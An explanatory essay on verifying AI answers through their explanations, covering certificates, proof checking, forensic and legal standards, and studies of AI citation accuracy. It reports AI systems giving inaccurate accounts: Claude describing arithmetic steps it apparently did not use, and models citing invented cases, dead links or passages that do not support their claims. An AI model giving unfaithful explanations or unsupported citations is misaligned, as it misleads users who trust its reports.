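# Using explanations to verify AI answers

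## What it means to verify an answer by its explanation

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems return an explanation with their answer, such as a cited source, a worked calculation, a proof, or a few paragraphs of reasoning. Verifying the answer by its explanation means using that material to establish that the answer is correct, without relying on trust in the system. This takes seconds for some questions, but for others even a long explanation barely helps the reader tell whether the answer is correct.

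*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to show how an explanation can let a person verify an answer. Suppose a system reports that a route leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the person has to solve the maze to check the answer, so the system has saved them no work. If it also draws the route, the person only has to trace it and check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. The work of checking then depends on the length of the route and not on the dead ends, and the person doesn't need to know how the system found the route or how good it usually is at mazes. Fok and Weld argue that even a system with a worse record than the person can be useful here, because the person can reject the bad routes and solve only those mazes unaided.

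A "no" has no such short check. If the system draws a line that runs into a wall, the person learns only that this line fails. To rule out every other route, they would have to do the original task themselves. Other evidence can sometimes prove a "no". In a flat maze with both openings in the outer wall, an unbroken run of wall that separates one opening from the other proves that no route exists. But someone has to think of asking for the wall instead of the route, and this method fails in a maze with bridges.

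Small changes to the question can also affect whether an explanation verifies the answer. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system names the nearest one. A route to that exit tells the person almost nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest routes to all three would be enough to make the help worthwhile. That may be true in practice, but the drawn routes prove only that routes of those lengths exist. The person must still search for shorter routes or trust the system that there are none.

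### The terms

An *explanation* is whatever comes with an answer to show why it is right or how the system reached it, such as the drawn route or a footnote. This broad usage follows *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, which counts any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process as an explanation. By this definition, a wrong or unintelligible explanation is still an explanation.

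*Verification* establishes that one particular answer is correct. Following the route verifies the "yes" for this maze. The system's record of 99 correct answers on its last 100 mazes is a decent reason for confidence, but it doesn't verify this answer. The *checker* is the person or program that tests the explanation, such as a reader who traces the route with a finger or a short script that compares the route with the map of the walls.

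A *certificate* is data, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer much easier to check than to find. The computer science paper *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input *x* and return an output *y* together with a certificate *w*. A checker receives all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is the correct output for *x*.

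One of McConnell and colleagues' examples has certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers, unlike the maze route. In everyday terms, a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled sit together. If this is possible, the certificate is the seating plan. If it is impossible, the certificate is a ring containing an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring must alternate between the tables, and because their number is odd, the last one sits at the same table as the first, with whom he has also quarrelled. The host only needs to see that this ring rules out a seating, not to know how the program found it or that every impossible guest list contains one. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple check is not sufficient unless the user can also understand why passing it proves the answer.

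Fok and Weld liken the maze route to the certificates of NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems, but a proposed solution is quick to check. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Given a finished colouring, the checker looks at each link once. The comparison is loose in one respect, since a computer can solve an ordinary maze quickly. The maze route saves human effort, and whether an explanation is worth having depends on who would otherwise do the work.

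The reliability of a check depends on two properties, soundness and completeness. A *sound* check never passes a wrong answer. Following the route drawn through a maze is a sound check of the answer "yes, there is a way through", because any line that joins the entrance to the exit without crossing a wall is a way through. A *complete* check never rejects a right answer. Testing whether a number above 2 is prime by asking only whether it is odd is complete, because every such prime is odd, but it is badly unsound, because it also passes odd numbers that aren't prime, such as 9.

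Following the route is not a complete check, because it can reject a correct answer. The system may be right that the maze has a way through and still draw a faulty line. McConnell and colleagues consider this acceptable because, when the certificate fails, either the answer is wrong or only the certificate is, and the user rejects the output in both cases. Rejecting a correct answer wastes some work, but an unsound check is worse because it can leave the user believing something false.

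### Whether the answer is right, and how the system got it

A student guesses that 91 is not prime and, when the teacher asks why, writes "7 × 13 = 91". This proves the answer is correct, but it isn't how the student reached it. Whether an AI system's answer is right and whether its explanation describes how it reached that answer are likewise separate questions, and evidence about one may not settle the other.

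An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the system reached its answer. A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong answer, as when a system copies a figure from a misprinted table and cites the table. Phillips and colleagues make the same distinction, using "decision accuracy" for whether the system's judgment is correct and "explanation accuracy" for whether the explanation reflects the process behind it. They note that a system can have either without the other.

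*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the result, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Evidence from Anthropic's own tools indicates that this description of the computation is false, though the company says those tools capture only part of what the network does. The explanation is still a good way to check the answer, because anyone can carry the one and confirm that the sum is 95.

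Fok and Weld hold that, for a single decision, whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer matters much less than whether it helps a person check that answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and justify it afterwards, and the justification is still useful if others can check it. Conversely, the weights of a large linear model (a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds the results) describe exactly how the model reached its output, but they are of very little use to a person deciding one case. Bryson makes a similar point about regulation in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, noting that a bank's auditor asks for its accounts and has no use for a map of its employees' synapses.

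The analogy with auditing a bank is limited because many AI answers come with nothing like the receipts an auditor can compare with the accounts. In those cases, information about how the system works may be the best evidence available. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights, as its reason, a blemish outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good grounds to distrust the diagnosis, but still has to read the scan from the beginning, because a system can be right for a bad reason. A credible reason doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either, because a system can highlight the right part of the lung and misjudge it.

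### Five explanations for one answer

The correct answer to "is 8191 prime?" is yes, because the only whole numbers that divide 8191 exactly are 1 and 8191. A system could support that answer in very different ways.

The system could cite an entry in a published table of primes. The checker can open the table, confirm that 8191 is in it, and look in a second table compiled by someone else. This is a *lookup*. It doesn't show the checker why 8191 is prime, and the answer's reliability depends on the people who made the table and how carefully the system read it.

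The AI could supply a program that tests numbers for primality, along with the program's output. The checker then has a stated method and can read the code, run it again, or write their own version and compare. But the code may still not do what its author intended. McConnell and colleagues describe the user of an ordinary program as being at its mercy, because the output looks the same whether or not a bug has corrupted it, and running the faulty code again will usually reproduce the fault.

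With a certificate, the checker can ignore the program. To certify that a number is not prime, one factor is enough, such as 7 for 91. A prime has no such factor, so its certificate is a short list of numbers for a brief calculation that, by a known theorem, proves the number is prime. The checker has to trust the theorem and their own arithmetic.

A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language so strict that a program can test each one. The checker still has to trust that program and confirm that the formal statement at the top of the proof means "8191 is prime" and not something similar, but little else is left to their judgment.

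Last, a trained network could return only the word "yes", as in the maze example. The checker then has no steps to test or sources to open. They can either check the network's record of accuracy on numbers of this size or do the work themselves.

These differences lie in the explanation, whatever kind of system produced it. A network can also output a certificate, and the checker should treat it just like one from a mathematician. McConnell and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their approach, since the user only has to understand the certificate, even if the method that produced the answer is far beyond them.

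The format of an explanation also doesn't determine how useful it is for verifying an answer. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both explain their answers by highlighting text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, one highlights a sentence from a trusted reference work that places his birth in Ulm, which is all a reader needs to verify the answer. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced it. The review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who looks only at the highlighted praise will accept the wrong answer. To check it safely, the reader has to read the whole review and do the task the system was supposed to do.

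### Written rules and learned weights

Older AI systems could often show their steps because people had written those steps. *Expert systems* drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, had a rule that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's certainty scale) that it is *Neisseria*.

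Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a doctor could question MYCIN about its reasoning. In their sample consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints Rule 37, listing the three conditions it has already established and the one that the doctor's reply will decide. The doctor then types HOW to learn how MYCIN established a condition. MYCIN cites Rule 27 for the organism's tolerance of oxygen and the doctor's own reply to question 11 for the Gram stain. It could give these explanations because it kept a record, during each consultation, of every goal it pursued, the rules it tried, and the reason for each failure.

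*Knowledge-Level Explanation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the general pattern. When a user asks "how", the system shows the rule that produced the conclusion. The user can then ask "how" about each condition of that rule, until they reach facts that somebody entered. This *rule trace* is faithful by construction because it shows the rules the program used.

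Whether the conclusion was right was a separate question. A doctor who doubted Rule 37 could read it but would find no argument for the figure of 0.8. Clancey later made this criticism in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, arguing that the rules condense an underlying understanding of disease and can be supported only by appealing to it.

A trained neural network has no such rules to print. It computes its output through a long series of arithmetic operations on stored numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training, not the specific behaviours that emerge. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, contrasts this with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because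 a programmer wrote that feature. Nobody wrote the steps a network uses to judge that a number is prime. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) says that researchers still understand very little about how language models work.

A network of this kind is an *opaque system*, meaning that no person can follow all its steps from input to answer. Some large language models are opaque even though anyone can download their weights. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that such networks are explainable, because an explanation that is complex and hard to understand is still an explanation. On this view, a printout of every multiplication behind the "yes" for 8191 could explain that output. The printout would be faithful, as MYCIN's traces were, but no checker could use it.

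The explanation that users of a language model normally see is a paragraph of prose, generated by the same weights that gave the answer. It may not match the computation behind the answer, as the sum of 36 and 59 showed. If the paragraph contains a certificate, the checker can test it without having to decide whether the explanation is faithful. If it contains only plausible remarks about prime numbers, both the answer and the explanation remain unverified.

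## Deciding which procedure an answer must be checked against

People know how to check whether 8191 is prime, but for many other questions the checker doesn't know what a proper check would involve and can mistake a plausible explanation for one. Suppose an AI system looks at a photograph of a ring and answers that it is 14-carat gold (585 parts gold in 1,000), explaining that the colour and the wear on the band are typical of that alloy. Before judging that explanation, the checker should ask how to determine a ring's gold content.

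Assay offices measure gold content by fire assay. The assayer weighs a scraping of the metal, wraps it in lead foil with some silver, and heats it in a porous cup that absorbs the lead and the base metals. Nitric acid then dissolves the silver, and the assayer weighs the gold that remains. If the scraping weighed 250 milligrams and the remaining gold weighs 146.25 milligrams, the gold content is 146.25 ÷ 250 = 0.585, or 14 carat. The system's remarks about colour include neither weight, so they can't replace an assay.

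An *accepted procedure* is a method for deriving answers to a kind of question. It has stated steps that others can repeat, and the competent community relies on it. Fire assay is both rigorous and accepted, but some methods are only one of these.

### Tests of rigour

A rigorous procedure has steps that a trained stranger could carry out from the written description. "Compare the two signatures carefully" fails this test, because it leaves open which features to compare and how much difference is too much.

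People who repeat the steps on the same material should also get the same result. Two assays of one alloy, for example, normally agree to about one part in a thousand. Agreement doesn't prove the result is correct, since two assayers who share a faulty balance will agree on a wrong figure. Disagreement is more informative because it gives a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. If two examiners answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and differ on 30, at least 30 of their 200 answers must be wrong, which is an average error rate of at least 15 per cent.

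It also matters which cases the procedure works for. Fire assay works for ordinary gold alloys, but metals such as iridium can stay behind with the gold and inflate the result. An assayer who knows this can test for them first. Without knowing a procedure's limits, a user may apply it to cases where it never worked.

Finally, someone must have measured how often the procedure gives each kind of wrong answer. If a method for matching crime-scene traces to people wrongly matches one innocent person in 20, a search through 40 innocent people will produce two false matches on average. If the rate is one in a million, a match is much stronger evidence, though the report of it could look identical. A mathematical proof has no error rate of this sort, because valid steps from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, but the people or machines that carry out the steps can still make mistakes.

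### Who accepts it, and why

Whether a procedure counts as accepted can depend on which community judges it. Astrologers, for example, accept the casting of horoscopes. A more useful community includes people who understand the method but don't make their living from it, such as statisticians for a matching technique.

The community's reasons for trusting the method also matter. It may have tested the method against known answers, or it may only have used it for a long time. Long use is good evidence if users would have noticed failures. A jeweller who buys gold on a wrong assay loses money when the next buyer retests it, so errors in fire assay tend to be discovered. In other fields, an expert can be wrong for decades without finding out.

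Bite-mark comparison is such a field. A forensic dentist takes a cast of a suspect's teeth, lays a tracing of the biting edges over a photograph of a mark on the victim's skin, and judges whether they fit. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeal court upheld the use of this testimony while acknowledging that no established science of identifying people by their bite marks existed. It reasoned in part that the trial judge had seen the casts, photographs and X-rays and could make the comparison himself. Courts elsewhere in the United States followed.

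The judge in *Marx* could check less than the court supposed. An overlay lets anyone see that a suspect's teeth fit a mark, but it doesn't show how many other people's teeth would fit equally well, or how far the skin had stretched. The dentists seldom learned of their mistakes, because a conviction seemed to confirm their match. An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992 after a dentist matched his teeth to a mark on the victim, and DNA evidence cleared him ten years later.

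When researchers tested bite-mark analysis, it failed at an early step. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by a council of scientists that advised the US president, describes a study in which certified examiners looked at 100 photographed injuries. They first had to say whether each photograph contained enough evidence to judge whether the mark was a human bite. The 38 examiners who finished the study all agreed on only 4 of the photographs. The council concluded that bite-mark analysis, which courts had admitted for some forty years, was far from meeting scientific standards.

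### A proof that nobody could read

The four-colour theorem presented the opposite difficulty. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat surface so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976.

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered the smallest such map. They listed well over a thousand patterns of neighbouring regions and proved that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then proved that it couldn't contain any. For each pattern, a four-colouring of a smaller map can be turned into a four-colouring of the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that the map needs five. A computer worked through the patterns one at a time, which took more than 1,000 hours. Mathematicians could read the general argument and the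 description of the program, but no one could follow all the individual cases by hand.

The computer's part of the proof did well on the tests of rigour. Its steps were explicit, its scope was exact, and others could repeat it with their own programs. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 patterns, which also needed a computer. Even so, many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof they couldn't read.

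The best-known statement of this unease is the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof must be convincing, possible to write out formally, and *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. The Appel–Haken proof can't be surveyed. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem have changed what they mean by "proof" and let an experiment into mathematics, because their belief depends partly on evidence that a computer worked properly.

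Tymoczko illustrated the danger with a story about Martian mathematicians. One of them, a genius named Simon, proves many results in the ordinary way. Later he supports new claims only by saying he has checked them, and his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" has the same logical form. People have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but it is evidence about the source, and the reader still sees no proof of the step.

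Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that Tymoczko had confused being a proof with being known to be one. Mathematicians survey a proof to find out whether it is correct. Finding another way to check it does not change the concept of proof. On this view, the four-colour proof was either valid or invalid from the day it was complete, regardless of who could read it.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker attacked a different premise in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980). They argued that ordinary proofs also depend on experience wherever they include a calculation. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions express it correctly, that the person or computer followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. If these assumptions make the four-colour proof experimental, a great deal of older mathematics is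 experimental too.

The history of the four-color theorem supports Detlefsen and Luker. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 1981, Ulrich Schmidt examined part of the Appel–Haken proof and found an error in the part worked out by hand, which Appel and Haken later repaired. Being able to read a proof evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will notice its mistakes.

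Tymoczko's point about evidence still holds despite these replies. A reader who can't follow the cases has to rely on the program and needs some reason to do so. Under Teller's distinction, that need concerns how we check a proof rather than what counts as one, and checking is what matters to someone with an AI system's answer.

### Acceptance as a social process

In the same year as Tymoczko's article, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which challenged the hope that programmers could make software trustworthy by proving it correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, find shorter versions, and use the theorem in other work, where a falsehood would probably cause trouble. A proof on paper is not enough by itself.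 A machine-made proof that a program is correct may run to thousands of dull lines that nobody wants to read or retell, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected it would never earn the same confidence.

The philosopher James Fetzer objected in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a community's acceptance can't make an argument valid, and that a valid argument may not be accepted. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem, for example, though it was invalid. Fetzer shared De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's doubts about proving programs correct, but his reason was that a proof concerns an abstract program, and no proof can guarantee how a physical machine will behave when it runs that program.

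A more practical reply is that the social process can apply to the checking program instead of to each proof. Many people read and test one small program, and can then rely on it for proofs that no one will read, including those that AI systems produced in 2026. This makes the community's work manageable. A person must still confirm that the program checked the right statement.

De Millo and his colleagues convincingly describe how confidence arises. But how well acceptance tests correctness depends on how likely the community is to catch an error. That likelihood was reasonable for a theorem that other mathematicians kept trying to use, but poor for bite-mark comparison.

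### How American courts choose

Judges have to decide whether a jury may hear the result of a technical procedure that neither judge nor jury understands well. Their rules for this decision are an attempt to write down tests of whether a procedure is accepted.

*Frye v. United States* (1923) concerned an early lie detector, which measured changes in a suspect's blood pressure. The appeals court for the District of Columbia excluded the result because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under this standard, judges don't have to assess the science themselves, but the outcome depends on how they define the field. If the field includes only people who practice the technique, almost any established technique will pass. The standard can also exclude a good method because it is new. Several states, including New York, still use versions of it.

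The US Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told judges to consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards govern its use. General acceptance remained one of the factors. The factors are a guide, so a judge can admit evidence that does badly on some of them, and many judges continued to admit bite-mark evidence after the ruling.

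Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires an expert's testimony to help the jury or judge who decides the facts, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The last condition matters for AI answers because a sound method can still produce a wrong result if it is applied to the wrong sample.

Lawyers have argued over how strictly judges should apply Rule 702 to forensic methods. *Conference on Proposed Amendments* (2019), the record of a meeting on the evidence rules, lists as its first issue whether to amend the rule to regulate forensic testimony in particular. A 2023 amendment was more general. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, explains that many courts had been leaving the rule's requirements for the jury to weigh. The amended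 rule requires the party offering the expert to show the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met. A judge who admits a result under this modest threshold has decided that the jury may consider it, but has not verified it.

### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but AI output can reach a jury without one. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would require such output to pass the same four tests as an expert's testimony. The version published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence except, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the output of simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

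The lawyers who responded to the proposal were divided. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Some respondents saw no problem yet to solve. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases. National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, complained that the rule could burden location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. Some critics also feared that the cost of experts would favour the richer side.

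The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note lists factors for judges to examine, which are largely the same tests of rigour adapted to software. They include whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

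The committee also advises in the note that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system learned and by presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. The committee would thus accept a measured record of past accuracy in place of an explanation, as long as someone can defend the measurement.

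Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes instead to extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses in American courts from repeating what another person said outside court, to statements by AI systems. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises the proposal. A police officer could not simply testify that a chatbot had named the culprit, though exceptions would let some AI statements in. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and no one can cross-examine software. That objection counts against using hearsay law to test AI statements, but much less against using it to exclude them. The harder problem for Bellin is that many of the exceptions rest on assumptions about people, such as that a dying person is unlikely to lie.

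Rule 707 is not in force. The committee chose not to publish its new draft for comment in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that speakers at expert panels on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the output of ordinary software. By 3 November, officials were moving towards shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

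### What a person refused credit can demand

European law addresses this from the perspective of the person affected by a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the information she had received didn't account for the refusal.

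The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2025). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

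Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because an ordinary person could not use either to challenge the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that if the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

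Suppose an agency starts everyone at 600 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and 25 for each recent change of address, and refuses anyone below 550. A customer has recently moved once and never missed a payment, so her score should be 600 − 25 = 575. But the agency has mistakenly recorded another person's missed payment against her name, which lowers her score to 535, so it refuses her. She can't find the mistake from the formula alone, but she can find it quickly if she also sees the data the agency used.

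The Court suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling the person how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. Computer scientists call this a *counterfactual explanation*. In the example, the agency could truthfully tell the customer that she would have passed if she hadn't moved house. But she would learn nothing about the missed payment, and might conclude that the refusal was correct.

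Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion in general terms. They find counterfactuals inefficient for detecting faulty data or computation, and propose that people should be able to test a limited number of changes of their own choosing. The customer could then enter her true record, see that it passes, and infer that the agency's record was wrong, even if she never saw the formula.

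Huang and Grote also distinguish challenging one decision from justifying the whole model. The customer can recognise a payment that isn't hers, but she can't be expected to find out whether missed payments predict default, or whether 550 is a sensible threshold, because that takes statistical skill and data on many customers. Huang and Grote assign that work to experts and to the organisations that use the model. An explanation that satisfies the Court can therefore show her that the agency applied its procedure correctly to her data, even if the procedure is poor.

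Whether anyone can give such an explanation depends on why the system is opaque. Müller's *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the institution could find out its reasons but the affected person doesn't know them. The Court's ruling can remedy this. With a trained network, even the experts may be unable to state the reasons, and a legal duty to explain doesn't change that. Müller worries that nobody can then survey the steps of a justification. This is close to Tymoczko's complaint about the four-colour proof, except that the mathematicians had the program and knew what each step was for.

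### Matching the procedure to the question

The checker should choose a procedure before reading the explanation closely, since a fluent explanation can make a weaker test seem adequate. It can differ from the procedure the system used, and some answers need more than one. If a system recommends a dose of medicine for a child, the checker might look up the recommended amount per kilogram, repeat the multiplication by the child's weight, and ask a doctor whether the medicine suits the illness, since the multiplication can be correct even if the medicine is wrong.

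The procedure determines what the explanation must contain. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, distinguishes information about how an organisation designed and runs its system from information about a particular outcome. A person checking one decision needs the data and reasoning behind it, which an account of how carefully the system was tested doesn't provide.

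| Kind of question | Accepted procedure | What the explanation must contain | Who can check it | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a law, record or reference work state? | Find the passage in an authoritative source | The source, its edition or date, and the exact passage | Any reader with access | Whether the source is right and still current |
| What is the result of a calculation? | Repeat a stated method, preferably with separate tools | Inputs, units, formula or code, and result | Anyone who can use the method | Whether the inputs are true and the method suits the question |
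| Is a mathematical statement true? | Proof, tested by specialists or a proof-checking program | Every step, or a formal proof together with the exact statement it proves | Specialists, or anyone who can run the program | Errors that readers missed; for a formal proof, the checking program and whether the statement matches the question |
| What does a material contain? | A standard laboratory method, such as fire assay | The sample's origin, the method, raw readings and margin of error | Another laboratory with part of the sample | Whether the sample represents the whole object |
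| Does a trace or an image come from this person? | A comparison method with measured error rates for similar material | The items compared, the steps, and the rates of false and missed matches | A second examiner who doesn't know the first result; a statistician for the error rates | Whether this match is one of the errors |
| Did an organisation apply its rule correctly to someone? | Apply the rule again to correct data | The procedure and principles, the person's data, and how they led to the result | The person, for the data; an auditor, for the calculation | Whether the rule is fair or predicts anything |
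| Does the evidence support a conclusion argued in prose? | Review of each premise and inference by people who know the field | Separate claims, the evidence for each, and the links between them | An informed reader, often a specialist | Evidence that the argument leaves out, and how much weight each point deserves |
| What will happen, or what does a pattern mean, when only an opaque system gives an answer? | None for the single answer | The system's measured accuracy on similar past cases | A statistician with access to those cases | Whether this answer is correct |

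## Checking an answer that was looked up

When a system looks up an answer, the checker has to find the cited passage and decide whether to believe it. This means checking that the source exists, that it contains the passage, that the passage supports the whole claim, that the source is authoritative and current for the question, and that no equally good source contradicts it. Testing a link takes seconds, but a proper search for contrary evidence can take days.

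### From the link to the passage

Sometimes the source doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Many systems now search the web before they answer, but they still produce false web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, including older models with web search, such as GPT-4.1, and two research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 per cent of the links were dead, and 3 to 13 per cent were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Rao and colleagues count this second group as invented, though some of the links may have led to real pages that the archive never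 saved.

A checker can run the same test by hand. If a dead link has an archived copy, the page existed and the copy may still verify the claim. If there is no archived copy, the checker should doubt the answer's other citations too. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-testing tool, dead links fell to under 1 per cent of the links in the final answers. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent, often because of paywalls or websites that block automated visitors.

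A working link can still lead to the wrong document. PubMed, a large index of medical research, numbers its entries in sequence, so a made-up number often belongs to a real article about something else. *Med-V1* (2026) told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to cite PubMed numbers directly. It found "content hallucination", where the article doesn't support the claim, at rates of 96.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 85.7 per cent for GPT-5. Comparing the title and authors in the answer with those on the page exposes many such errors.

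The next step is to find the passage. An exact quotation makes this easy because the checker can search the page for it. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 questions about sections of four American clinical guidelines. The models were given the sections and told to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program then searched the guidelines for the quotations. Eleven models attached a genuine quotation to over 90 per cent of their claims. The other three, all small models, did much worse. Only 69 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the text.

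A genuine quotation may support only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. The best model on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3 per cent. Where support was incomplete, the claim usually added a detail that the quotation lacked. Some claims strengthened a recommendation, extended it to more patients, or turned an association into a cause. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an older case in which GPT-4 recommended a starting shock of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic machines, which send it in both directions.

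To catch such errors, the checker can split the claim into who, what, how much, when and how strongly, and look for each part in the passage. A part missing from the passage doesn't prove the claim false. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. Claude had read most of the missing evidence but hadn't quoted it.

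### Authority, date and contradiction

A passage can support every word of a claim and still be out of date. If a system cites *Frye v. United States* for the test that federal courts apply, the passage supports the claim, but *Daubert* has replaced that test. The same citation could still be good for a question about New York courts. The checker therefore has to look for later rulings, newer editions or retractions that bear on the question, because an outdated answer gives little sign of its age. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that assistants still named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

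Other sources never had much authority. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers about dietary supplements from Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 3,081 links in those answers, 72.7 per cent went to sources the study classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other medical websites without oversight. This share may understate the problem, because the study counted food and drug manufacturers' own websites as verified.

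Contrary evidence is harder to notice because the answer may not mention it. For example, a system might cite a trial that found a benefit and omit a larger one that found none. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (2025) warns that relevant medical studies may conflict. The checker has to search for contrary sources and can't fully prove that none exist.

An AI search is a weak substitute if the system can't open much of the literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The best tool found 42, compared with 102 in an earlier search by people. Two of the tools could use the browser on a researcher's computer, and after he logged in to his university library, their totals rose from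 42 to 82 and from 15 to 79. A system may therefore report no contrary evidence because it couldn't get past a paywall.

### Aspirin in pregnancy

In one example from Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a doctor should advise a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The guideline passage it quoted recommended counselling about "low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia".

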